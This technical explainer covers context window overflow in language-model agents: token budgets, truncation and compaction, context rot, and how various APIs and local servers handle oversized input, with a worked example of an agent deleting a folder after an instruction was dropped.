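# Context window overflow in language models and the agents built on them

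## What a context window is and what overflows it

Context window overflow (CWO) occurs when the combined length of a language model's input and output would exceed what the model can handle in one call, or a smaller limit set by the application. Depending on the software, the request may fail, the answer may break off, or earlier text may be dropped before the model reads it. In an ordinary chat, the result is usually a confused reply. In an agent, the model's output triggers actions such as editing a file or sending an email, so a missing sentence can lead to a wrong action.

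### Tokens, the window and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists windows of 200,000 tokens for some Claude models and 1 million for others. The smaller size holds very roughly 150,000 English words.

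Definitions of the context window differ on whether it includes the model's output. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines the window as the maximum input for a single call, so an answer that stops halfway for lack of room does not count as an overflow. Anthropic includes the response, as does *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a description of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by a member of the company's technical staff. Including the output is the better definition to use, because the input may already have taken the space that the answer needs.

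In an agent, a program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and decides what text to keep. Bolin describes its work as a loop. The harness sends the model the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before the conversation in every call), the tool definitions and the user's message. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the tool result (the text that the tool returns) to the input, and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. If the user then writes again, the harness sends the whole conversation, including the tool results, along with the new message.

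This resending is why agents overflow their context windows much more readily than chatbots do. The model carries nothing over between calls, so each call's input has to contain everything the model needs for that call. According to *LLM-as-Code* (2026), the input grows as the number of steps times the average output of a step, with no upper bound on a long task. Bolin notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Large windows delay overflow, but *KVMem* (2026) reports that repeated file reads, tool traces, logs, edits and discussion can still exhaust 200,000 tokens in a realistic coding workspace.

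### The condition for overflow

A call overflows when the parts of the input and the output add up to more than the limit:

$$S + D + H + R + N + O > L$$

| Term | What it covers | Tokens in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| S | System prompt | 4,000 |
| D | Tool definitions: the name, parameters and purpose of each tool | 11,000 |
| H | History: earlier messages, replies, tool calls and tool results (here 50 tool steps of 3,000 tokens) | 150,000 |
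| R | Retrieved text: passages that the application looks up in a document store and adds to the input | 12,000 |
| N | New input: the latest user message or tool result | 500 |
| O | Output, including reasoning tokens | up to 32,000 |
| L | The context window, or a smaller limit | 200,000 |

The input here is 177,500 tokens, which fits in the 200,000-token window. The developer also reserves part of the window for the answer, usually through a parameter such as max_tokens, and reserving 32,000 tokens brings the total to 209,500. An answer of 2,000 tokens still fits, but one that needs more than 22,500 runs into the limit. The developer cannot tell which will happen by counting the input because, as OpenAI points out, an input count does not predict the length of the output.

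The user's own message makes up less than 0.3% of the input in this example, and the user sees little of the rest. IBM's *What is a context window?* mentions that chatbots often hide the system prompt from the user, and that even line breaks and special characters take up space. Reasoning models also generate hidden reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before giving the visible answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts these at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, so even a two-line answer can use up most of a large token allowance.

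### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to AWS's *Context window overflow*, a post on the AWS Security Blog by Nur Gucu, a security engineer at Amazon Web Services. AWS News' *Context window overflow* (2024) dates the post to 8 July 2024. Gucu defined context window overflow (CWO) as the case in which system input, client input and model output together exceed the model's window, and stressed that retrieved text counts as input. Gucu listed lost information, garbled or incomplete output, and output that someone can misread as effects, and singled out systems with an agent that "performs actions based directly on the model output". The post illustrates overflow with a toy window of 20 tokens and two sample prompts. Gucu names no model for the prompts and reports no failure rates, so the post is a reasonable source for the definition but a poor one for how often overflow or its effects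 occur.

Usage of the term has since changed, even within AWS. AWS's *Threats and mitigations* lists CWO as a security threat in which the model forgets earlier instructions, and includes data leaks and unauthorized actions among the results. AWS's *Model Context and Memory* uses the term only when new text pushes out the oldest. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025), by Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM Research, applies the term to a single tool result too large for the model to take in. *BenchOverflow* (2026) uses "overflow" for excessively long answers to plain-text prompts, which may cause CWO but can also occur when the window is nearly empty.

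### Four problems under one name

Most of the confusion goes away once four situations have separate descriptions.

The input may be too long for the model itself. Labate and colleagues tested an agent with a tool that returns the electronic structure of a molecule as a 128 × 128 × 128 grid, a little over two million numbers. They estimated that passing the grid to the model would have brought the run to about 20.8 million tokens, some twenty times the largest window in Anthropic's documentation. The run ended in an error at that step. OpenAI's API also rejects inputs longer than the window by default.

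An input that fits the model's context window may still exceed a smaller limit imposed by the application or its host. AWS attributes such limits to endpoint configurations, interface constraints, batch processing and developers' own settings. According to Anthropic's documentation as of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 1 million tokens on Anthropic's own platform but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry, so a 300,000-token request would overflow only on Foundry. Other limits apply to the size of the request rather than its token count. The error that stopped Labate and colleagues' run concerned the size of the message body, and Anthropic warns that requests with many images or large documents may reach a request size limit before the token limit. Harnesses also add their own limits deliberately. *OptiMAS* (2026) describes one with soft, hard and force limits, each of which triggers a stronger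 intervention than the one before.

Even when the input fits, generation may reach the end of the window or the output allowance before the answer is complete. With a reasoning model, this can happen before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but receives nothing readable. OpenAI advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Unlike a refused request, which produces an error, a truncated answer arrives as a response, and a harness that doesn't check for truncation may treat it as complete.

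Finally, the harness may remove text to prevent these outcomes. It can truncate, dropping text by position or age, or compact, replacing older history with a shorter summary. Bolin explains that Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. The harness may keep the full record on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues stress that the model no longer receives what compaction discarded, and later compactions start from the earlier summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

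In this last case, the request fits in the context window and the model answers without an error, so strictly speaking nothing overflows. This is often what people mean when they say that a model "forgot" its instructions, and it is probably the hardest of the four cases to notice from outside.

### Context rot

Context rot is the loss of accuracy as the input grows, even when all of it fits in the window. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual rather than sudden, and according to *LLM-as-Code*, it begins well before the window fills. Tirmazi and colleagues use "effective context window" to mean the size, smaller than the full window, beyond which the model's reasoning is no longer acceptable.

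Context rot and removed text cause similar symptoms, and people confuse them. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on software engineering with several agents, uses the term "context window exhaustion" for a case in which an agent with 180,000 tokens of context in a 200,000-token window began to invent function signatures that did not exist in the codebase. The input fit with 20,000 tokens to spare, so those figures don't suggest overflow. Context rot seems more likely, though models also invent function names when the input is short.

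A log of the exact input to each call makes it much easier to tell whether the model failed to use an instruction or never received it. If the instruction is in the log, a larger window will not help, but a shorter input might. If it is absent, the model had no instruction to follow, so switching to a better model will not fix the problem.

### The comparison with buffer overflow

Gucu introduces CWO by comparing it with buffer overflow, a flaw security researchers have known for decades. NIST, the US standards institute, defines buffer overflow as a condition in which more input can enter a data holding area than the area can hold, "overwriting other information". An attacker can use it to crash a system or to insert code and take control. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that sets aside 20 characters for a surname and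 copies in whatever the user types. If the surname has 24 characters, the excess is written to neighbouring memory.

CWO resembles a buffer overflow in its cause. In both cases, somebody else controls the length of the input, and the program does not check it against a fixed capacity. The effects differ because CWO changes which text the model receives but does not overwrite the harness's code or data. It can do damage only through the model's answer and what the harness does with that answer. Unlike a program with an overflowed buffer, which can end up running code that its developers never wrote, an agent after CWO still has only the tools that its developers gave it, although it can do a lot of harm if those tools include a shell.

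(Gucu also describes the window as a ring buffer that loses its oldest token for each new one, an account that does not fit interfaces which refuse an oversized request.)

The difference affects how to fix an overflow. MITRE recommends checking the size of input strings and, if necessary, truncating them to a reasonable length before copying them. The same check applies to language models, and Gucu recommends it too. Truncating the surname removes four letters and makes the program safe, but truncating an agent's input may delete the one instruction that kept the agent from making a foolish mistake.

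*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) offers a closer analogy, treating the window as a computer's physical memory and files and databases as the larger store behind it. When physical memory fills up, an operating system moves some of the contents to disk and fetches them back when a program needs them. In the paper's scheme, the model similarly requests content that has left the window. The analogy is imperfect because a processor detects a missing page of memory automatically, while a model can request missing text only if something in the remaining input shows that the text existed.

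### An invented example

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a file server by deleting large folders that nobody has opened for years. A minute later, the manager sends a second message telling the agent to leave the folder "scans-2019" alone because the auditors need it until Friday. The agent starts listing folders, and each listing is added to the history. After about sixty tool calls, the input exceeds the harness's own limit of 150,000 tokens. The harness keeps the system prompt and the original task but drops the oldest of the other messages, including the one about the auditors.

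The next input contains the task and a new listing. The listing shows "scans-2019" as the largest folder on the server, last opened six years ago. Judging only by this input, that folder is the best candidate for deletion. The model requests the deletion, the harness runs the command, and the tool returns a message that 212 gigabytes are now free.

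## Working out whether a request will fit

The agent in that example exceeded its limit after about sixty tool calls, which its developer could have predicted with a few minutes of arithmetic. The procedure is to find the real limit, subtract the output allowance, count each part of the input with the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and check that the total fits in what remains. This check has to be repeated before every call. The documented limit is sometimes wrong, and the usual shortcuts for counting tokens can be off by a factor of two or more.

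### Finding the real limit

As of late 2026, the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have context windows of about one million tokens, while the model that runs on Apple's phones has a window of about four thousand. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Models overview*, Google's documentation for Firebase AI Logic (a kit for calling Gemini models from mobile and web apps) and Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for app developers.

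| Model | Limit in tokens | Largest output | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 in total, with at most 922,000 of input | 128,000 | October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1 million in total | 128,000 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen | 1,048,576 of input | 65,536 (32,768 for Argon and Carbon without streaming) | November 2026 |
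| Apple's on-device model | 4,096 in total | Part of the 4,096 | March 2026 |

The advertised window is not always the limit to check a request against. GPT-6 Astra has an advertised window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts only 922,000 tokens of input, so a request with a million tokens of input is too long. Google's figure covers the input alone. However, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe an option for very long answers that allows up to 1,048,576 tokens minus the length of the input, so a longer input leaves less room for the answer.

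Apple's limit covers everything in a session: instructions, prompts, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's responses. Apple says a model on a phone needs a small window to run efficiently. According to IBM, GPT-3.5 had the same 4,096-token window when ChatGPT launched with it in late 2022, so phone developers now have to budget about as tightly as everyone did then. Apple also has a larger model on its servers, and a participant in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a developer forum thread from June 2026, gives its window as 32,000 tokens, based on Apple's conference sessions.

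Documentation can also be wrong. In *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a robotics model had a documented limit of 1,048,576 input tokens, but the API rejected anything above 131,072. When the user queried the API for the model's limits, it also returned 131,072, and the documentation later changed to match.

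It is therefore better for a program to look up the limit when it runs, because a table of limits in the code goes out of date. Anthropic's Models API returns the maximum input and output for each model, and InfoQ (2026) reports that iOS 26.4 added a contextSize property so that apps need not hardcode 4,096. AI Alliance's *Context Window Awareness*, a guide to an agent-building tool called Gofannon, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 200,000 tokens, although Anthropic gives 1 million. A limit listed too low only wastes space, but one listed too high, like the one in the robotics documentation, makes calls fail. Gofannon also assumes 128,000 tokens for any model missing from its table, which is cautious for a large hosted model but 31 times the limit of Apple's model.

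The relevant limit is the one set by the service that will handle the request, because the same model can have different limits on different hosts. A chat app's window can also differ from its model's. Android Authority distinguishes a Gemini model's window from the one Google's chat app gives users, and complains that Google doesn't make the difference clear.

### Counting the input

Word and character counts give a rough estimate of a request's length in tokens, but the estimate is not precise enough near the limit. Even for plain English, the ratio of tokens to words varies. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 words, and IBM suggests about 1.5 tokens per word. A 100,000-word report could therefore be between 125,000 and 167,000 tokens long. If 40,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window are already in use, the report fits on the low estimate and overflows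 on the high one.

AI Alliance warns in its guide that dividing the number of characters by four undercounts the tokens in code by 30–50%, because code has more tokens per character than prose. It reports no test behind that range. If the range is right, source files estimated at 100,000 tokens actually contain 143,000 to 200,000, enough at the top of the range to fill a 200,000-token window.

The ratio also depends on the language. Apple gives three to four characters per token for languages in the Latin alphabet, such as English, but roughly one for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A developer who divides the number of characters in a Japanese text by four gets about a quarter of the real token count. IBM cites an October 2024 study in which a sentence in Telugu, a language of southern India, took more than seven times as many tokens as its English equivalent, despite having far fewer characters.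 That figure comes from a single sentence, so it isn't a general conversion rate. But an application tested only in English may well overflow for people who write in other languages.

Counting the characters in the written prompt misses some of the input. Images take up tokens, and Google's Firebase kit treats each page of a PDF as an image. Tool definitions also take up tokens on every call. Apple's framework converts the developer's data types into JSON schemas (text that describes the structure of data) and passes these to the model, so a type with many fields adds tokens that aren't in the written prompt. Apple recommends offering the model no more than three to five tools.

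Reasoning tokens are harder to budget for, and the rules for counting them are complicated. Anthropic's API drops them from the history once the user sends a new message. But during a run of tool calls, the harness has to return the reasoning together with the matching tool result. An agent that works for an hour without a new user message can therefore accumulate reasoning that the API would have dropped in an ordinary chat.

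Different models may split the same text into different tokens, so the count should come from the tokenizer of the model that will receive the text. Anthropic offers a token counting API, Google offers countTokens, and Apple offers tokenCount(for:), which also accepts tool definitions and earlier entries in a session. Anthropic describes its counter as a way to estimate usage, so it makes sense to leave a small margin even when using it.

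Oracle A-Team, an engineering blog, describes a proof of concept at Oracle in which a workflow fetched customer account records and passed the whole response to a language model. The request failed because it came to 1,245,073 tokens and the configured limit was 272,000. The workflow had asked for every field of each account, with up to 500 accounts per page. If the page was full and the records made up nearly all of the input, each record took about 2,500 tokens, and no more than about 110 would have fitted. The developers got the total from the error message, but they could have got the same number by counting the tokens before the call.

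### Reserving the output and checking before every call

With the limit and the counts known, the developer subtracts the output allowance and sees how much work the rest will hold. In an agent the useful unit is the step, meaning one tool call and its result. Using the symbols from the overflow condition, and writing k for the tokens that a step adds and X for any unusually large extra result, the number of steps that fit is:

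$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{L - S - D - O - X}{k} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose a model has a 200,000-token window. Reserving 3,000 tokens for the system prompt, 12,000 for tool definitions and 16,000 for output leaves 169,000. If each step adds 7,500 tokens, the agent has room for 22 steps, with 4,000 tokens left for the user's request. If one tool returns an extra 60,000 tokens, perhaps because the agent opened a log file without checking its size, only 109,000 tokens remain, which is enough for 14 steps instead of 22.

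A developer doing this calculation in advance has to use an average step, but real steps vary a lot, so the harness has to repeat the check before every call, using the input it is about to send. AI Alliance recommends refusing any call whose assembled prompt takes up more than 80% of the window. In the example, that limit is 160,000 tokens of input, which allows 19 steps instead of 22.

Checking input against a percentage of the window doesn't replace subtracting the output allowance, however. If a model has a 400,000-token window and reserves 128,000 tokens for output, its input can't exceed 272,000 tokens, yet an 80% check would allow 320,000. The Oracle case may have involved a limit of this kind. Oracle A-Team doesn't name the model, but 272,000 is exactly what remains when 128,000 is subtracted from 400,000, and AI Alliance lists a 400,000-token window for GPT-5.

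Some models also receive a running token count. Anthropic's API gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 and certain other models the size of the window at the start, then adds a line after each tool call, such as 35,000 tokens used and 965,000 remaining. This may help a model plan its work, but it can't replace the check in the harness, because a model with plenty of room left can still request a file of two million tokens.

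### How much accuracy falls before the window is full

Even when a request fits, the model may be less accurate because the request is long, an effect called context rot. Several papers from 2026 measured this effect. Most found that accuracy falls with length, but the size of the drop varied widely between papers.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared the most models, testing 35 on questions about documents in the input. It tested 26 of them with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. Accuracy was lower at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points and a mean of 12.4. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, and one model lost nothing. The study used each model's best temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and best hardware platform at each length, so poor settings probably don't explain the drop.

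Much of the loss came from fabrication, where a model answers questions about something that isn't in the documents. The fabrication rate rose from 41.67% to 53.89% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3.37% to 12.43% for GLM 4.5 Air. For an agent, fabricating an answer is worse than failing to find one, because the harness can't easily distinguish an invented file name from a real one until a tool call fails or succeeds on the wrong file.

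The same study shows that the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. Llama 4 Scout fabricated answers 44.44% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 52.22% at 128,000. AI Alliance lists its window as about 3.5 million tokens, the largest in the AI Alliance guide.

*The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) estimates a much smaller loss, 1–2% per 100,000 tokens for models of Claude's Opus class. The paper bases this on observations over some sixty working sessions and calls for independent validation. The median drop in the document study was at least five times as steep over a similar number of tokens. The models and tasks differ, so both figures could be right, but a developer who plans around 1% per 100,000 tokens is relying on rather thin evidence.

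The decline may also be sudden. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* describes performance that holds steady and then drops sharply. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in open Qwen models with a maximum of 128,000 tokens. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the precision and completeness of an answer, stayed at 0.55–0.56 up to a critical length and then fell to 0.3. One model family is not much evidence about others, but if they behave like this, an average loss per 100,000 tokens is close to useless for planning, because a model can do well in every test below the critical length and much worse above it.

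Some of these results are difficult to interpret because longer material is often harder. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from the input and apply it. Every model did worse as the context grew, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 held up best, but it solved only 16.2% of tasks with contexts of 32,000 tokens or more. *CL-bench* notes that learning from extensive material is inherently more difficult, so length alone can't explain the whole decline. Increasing the reasoning effort helped more of the models at longer lengths, but reasoning uses up the output allowance.

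*FronTalk* (2026) is closer to agent work. Its models build web pages over many rounds of feedback, and the context can exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed relatively well, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 started with high pass rates that dropped sharply in later turns. On a subset of 12 dialogues with 426 test cases, shrinking the context improved Claude Sonnet 4's results, even with a limit of only 10,000 tokens. The sample is small, but the comparison is useful because only the amount of context changed. At every limit, the model still did worse than when it received the task in a single turn.

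In long web searches, the loss can look like giving up too early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) studied four flagship models on three benchmarks and found that they gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, long before the window was full. It also tested seven ways of managing the context. These worked by reducing the context's peak length, so the models kept searching when they would otherwise have stopped.

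Researchers still disagree about what causes context rot. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes context rot in retrieval to competition within the input more than to length. An earlier paper it cites is titled *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, which is close to the opposite claim. If competition is the main problem, ten old versions of the same file in an agent's history do more harm than a long unrelated document, and a developer should remove near-duplicates first.

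All of these measurements are limited as a guide to the models in the table above, because they cover older models and mostly use inputs of 128,000 tokens or less, about an eighth of a current window. Newer models probably do better at 128,000 tokens, but these scores don't show how they do at 800,000.

### Choosing a working limit

The evidence supports stopping well short of the advertised window, but it doesn't establish what percentage to fill. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the models in the document study lost between 0 and 28 points, so a rule that suited models at one end of that range would not suit those at the other. AI Alliance recommends filling only 40% of the window with the material for a batch job, but that figure is meant to leave room for prompts, the response and counting errors, and isn't based on where accuracy begins to fall.

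It is better to set the working limit by testing. A developer can run tasks with known answers after histories of 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and set the limit below the length at which results get noticeably worse. The histories should be real ones from the same agent, because random filler contains little that could be mistaken for the right answer, and the model may therefore do better in the test than in use.

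Price can also limit the size of a request. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, it doubles that rate for the whole request and raises the output rate by half. Without caching, 272,000 tokens of input cost $2.72 and 280,000 cost $5.60. An agent whose input stays just above the threshold incurs the higher rates on every call.

A low working limit also has drawbacks. If the developer in the worked example caps each call at 100,000 tokens, including the output, the agent can take 9 steps before the harness has to remove something. After the extra 60,000-token result, it can take only one. The harness has to shorten the history much more often, and each time it may drop a message like the one about the auditors. A developer who lowers the limit to avoid context rot therefore needs a reliable way to keep instructions.

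### Whether larger windows solve the problem

A larger window prevents overflow in many tasks. With a million tokens instead of 200,000 and everything else unchanged, the agent in the example gets 129 steps instead of 22. Five times the window gives nearly six times the steps because the system prompt, tools and output allowance don't grow with it. An 80-step job would overflow the smaller window but fit easily in the larger one, where the harness wouldn't have to drop or summarise anything. IBM also associates larger windows with better accuracy, fewer hallucinations and more coherent answers, although it cites a 2023 paper in which models used information in the middle of a long input less well.

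*LLM-as-Code* takes the opposite view, arguing that a bigger window only postpones an inevitable overflow as long as the harness sends the whole history on every call. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* goes further and treats it as axiomatic that every window is finite and that quality declines in every model as the window fills. The finite window is hard to dispute, but the decline looks less universal, since one model in the document study showed none between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, although that is only part of its range.

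*LLM-as-Code* instead has an ordinary program run the loop and call the model only for individual judgements. Each call receives the chain of tasks above it and short summaries of finished subtasks, so its length depends on how deeply the tasks are nested, not on how many steps came before. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, this design scored 86.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in at most 15 steps. The paper compares that with 72.1% for the same model on the public leaderboard, where it had up to 100 steps. The design changed what controls the loop as well as how much text the model receives, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shorter context.

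Cost is a stronger reason not to rely on the window alone. Each call resends the history, so the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In the example, the 22 calls that fit in the smaller window carry about 2.1 million input tokens in total, while the 129 calls in the larger window carry about 64 million, or 31 times as many tokens for about six times as many calls. Caching reduces the cost considerably. OpenAI, for example, charges a tenth of the normal rate for input it has already stored. Even so, Tirmazi and colleagues put the cost of reading an 800,000-token history once with Claude Fable 5 at $8 before caching, and an agent may read its history hundreds of times.

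Waiting for larger windows isn't a reliable plan either, because newer models can have smaller ones. In October 2024 IBM listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 2 million tokens, about twice what Google documents for Gemini 4. Google's documentation doesn't explain the change, though cost and context rot are plausible reasons.

A larger window works for a task with a known maximum size, if tests show that accuracy holds at that size. It doesn't help much with an agent that runs indefinitely or whose tools can return any amount of text. Oracle's request for 500 account records would have been too long for every model in the table.

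## What happens when the input is too long

Oracle's request for 500 account records failed with an error message that gave the exact token count. This was close to the best possible outcome, because other software would have cut some of the records or instructions and let the model answer from the rest. The result depends more on the service and the harness than on the model. They may refuse the request, drop the oldest text, drop text from the middle, or drop text and notify the application. Several widely used products have changed their defaults since the start of 2025, so older tutorials and forum answers are often wrong.

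### Refusing the request

OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* describes a truncation setting with two values, "disabled" (the default) and "auto". Under "disabled", an input longer than the context window fails with a 400 error, the standard web code for a bad request. The harness still has the whole input and can select which parts to shorten.

The error can be puzzling when the service adds text to the input. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had moved an app from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 reported frequent "context_length_exceeded" errors. The system prompt had only about 7,000 characters, or very roughly 1,750 tokens, and users wrote very short messages. But the app also let the model search files and passed an identifier for the previous response, which makes the service add the earlier conversation. Either the search results or the earlier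 conversation could have caused the overflow, and neither would be included in a count of the text in the request. Unlike Oracle's error, this one gave no token count.

Anthropic has twice changed how its API handles requests whose prompt and output tokens together exceed the context window. *Understanding the context window*, an older version of its documentation, explains that the API silently truncated the context before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and returned a validation error starting with that model. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the API accepts such requests for Claude 4.5 and newer models, and stops generation if it reaches the limit.

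In the earlier budget example, 177,500 tokens of input and an output allowance of 32,000 exceeded a 200,000-token window by 9,500. Under the oldest policy, the API would have removed some text without notice. Under the second, it would have refused the request even if the answer needed only 500 tokens. Under the current policy, the model has up to 22,500 tokens for its answer, and the stop reason shows whether it ran out of space. Developers using the older models can opt in to this behaviour. It is more convenient than the validation error, but the API still returns an error if the input alone is too long.

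Apple's framework throws an exceededContextWindowSize error when a session grows past the on-device model's limit of 4,096 tokens. Even a series of short messages can trigger it. The app then has to start a new session and copy over any content worth keeping.

A refusal protects an agent only if the harness detects it. llama.cpp's *server : return HTTP 400 if prompt exceeds context length* describes a fault in this open-source program for running models on one's own hardware. When an application asked for a streamed answer and the prompt was too long, the server returned status 200, which means success, and put the error in the body of the response. A harness that checked only the status would have treated the error as an ordinary reply. By late October 2025 the developers had changed the status to 400.

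### Dropping part of the input

With truncation set to "auto", OpenAI's API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the input fits. *Class Response.Truncation*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, has an earlier wording in which "auto" drops items from the middle. In the file-server agent's conversation, dropping from the beginning removes the manager's original task first and the message about the auditors soon afterwards. Dropping from the middle could spare both and remove old folder listings instead, if the protected part at the start is long enough.

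OpenAI's current description of the "auto" truncation setting makes no exception for system messages, so a developer who turns it on should test whether it drops the system prompt. Instructions can also disappear without any overflow. If an application continues a conversation by passing the previous response's ID, the API does not carry over that response's "instructions" field, so the application has to send it again on every call.

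The "auto" setting may also start cutting earlier than documented. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that it reduced anything over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, on several models with much larger windows. This is one person's report, and the cause is unclear. A developer can check for this by comparing the number of input tokens in the API's usage report with the number sent.

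OpenAI's Realtime API, mainly used for spoken conversation, has its own "auto" truncation setting. In the forum thread *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, a member inferred from the phrase "post-instruction conversation tokens" that the setting drops the oldest part of the conversation but keeps the initial system message. That reading is plausible, but it is based on the wording of a parameter description, not on a test.

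A system can also choose what to drop by relevance instead of age or position. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that splits documents into chunks, ranks the chunks by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the prompt fits. The setting never drops the last few messages, and if those don't fit, the API returns an error. For questions about a collection of documents, ranking by relevance works better than dropping the oldest text, since the order of retrieved documents often means little. The ranking can still go wrong. For a question about refunds, the system may rank a refund policy highly and a separate page of exceptions much lower, because the exceptions use different words.

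A library can also truncate the input before the developer's program sends it to the server. According to *Build the Chat Prompt*, in the manual for the chat application library kani, kani always includes the system prompt and any messages the developer has marked for inclusion, then adds as many of the latest messages as fit. One of LangChain's wrappers, which connect applications to models, has a default limit of 2,048 tokens and removes the excess from the start of any longer input. In both cases the server receives only the shortened input, so a developer who relies on it to reject oversized requests may never see an error.

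### Notifying the application

The Prompt API is a browser interface that lets web pages use a model on the user's device. When a new prompt doesn't fit, the browser removes the oldest exchanges, one prompt and its response at a time, and fires a contextoverflow event to notify the page. It never removes the system prompt. If clearing the history wouldn't free enough room, the call fails and the browser removes nothing.

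The event helps an agent only if the harness responds to it rather than just logging it. For instance, the harness might stop all tool calls until it has restored the standing instructions.

llama.cpp reports truncation in a field of the response. The project's own tests, in llama.cpp's *test_ctx_shift.py*, expect the "truncated" field to be true when the server has removed part of a long prompt. They expect the same value when a four-word prompt leads to an answer that runs until there is no room left. The harness therefore can't tell from this field alone whether the input or the output is incomplete.

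Notices to users can be even vaguer. *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, a thread on a Google developer forum, is named after a message telling users that the conversation had grown too large. One user saw it while still on the first prompt and complained that the system then mixed up three or four conversations. Users could tell from the message that text was missing but not which text, so they had to work out what to repeat.

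### What local servers do

People who run models on their own hardware are more likely to have their input silently truncated, because memory is scarce and servers often default to a small context window. The three programs below handle overlong input differently.

llama.cpp now refuses by default. Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for its server, lists "context shift" as disabled. This feature removes old tokens so that generation can continue past the limit. In the August 2025 change that disabled it, ggerganov (2025), a member of the project, explained that it had been useful for models that simply continue raw text but was now causing a lot of confusion. Chat models receive a conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. If the server cuts through the middle of a message, it may remove the marker and leave the text without a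 clear author. ggerganov strongly recommended against using the feature for chat.

The project's tests show how much the setting matters. They give the server a window of 512 tokens, shared between two slots for simultaneous requests, so each request has 256. The prompt has 301 tokens. With context shift off, the server refuses it, which may surprise a developer who set the window to 512. With context shift on, the server drops the first 128 tokens, keeps the last 173, and generates 96 more, shifting again when the slot fills. Only 45 tokens had to go for the prompt itself to fit. The server removed nearly three times as many because it works in blocks of half a slot. (These numbers come from an older version. Newer ones let requests share one pool of memory when the number of slots is automatic.)

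vLLM, which companies often use to serve open models to many users, also returns an error by default. A request can set truncate_prompt_tokens to have the server keep only the last part of the prompt.

Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, truncates the input instead. Its default window depends on the graphics card. Ollama's *Context length* gives defaults of 4,000 tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. Ollama's FAQ still gives a single default of 4,096, which matches only the smallest tier. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents and coding tools, about sixteen times the default on an ordinary gaming PC.

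According to a comment in an older version of Ollama's code, the server drops messages that don't fit but always includes the system messages and the latest message. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a third-party course, describes the same behavior and adds that the server records the loss only in its debug log, which is off by default. This rule would keep the system prompt in most long chats, but it can't keep everything if the latest message is too long, for example after someone pastes in a report.

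giocomai, in *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, quotes a log entry from such a loss, recorded when Ollama's default window was 2,048 tokens. The prompt had 8,923 tokens, and the server cut it to 2,048, discarding 77% of the text although the model could have handled a much longer input. The entry also contains "keep=5", which suggests that the server kept the first five tokens and the last 2,043. Five tokens are too few to hold most instructions. The user would have seen only an answer that did not match the request.

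These are the defaults as of late 2026, as far as the documentation establishes them:

| Software | When the input is too long | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API | Error | "auto" drops the oldest items |
| Anthropic's API, Claude 4.5 and newer | Error | If only input plus max_tokens is too long, generates up to the limit |
| Apple's on-device model | Error | The app starts a new session |
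| Prompt API in browsers | Drops the oldest exchanges and fires contextoverflow | Error if the prompt still doesn't fit |
| llama.cpp | Error | Context shift drops a block of old tokens |
| vLLM | Error | An option keeps only the last tokens |
| Ollama | Drops the oldest messages | An option turns truncation off |

### Whether the window is a ring buffer

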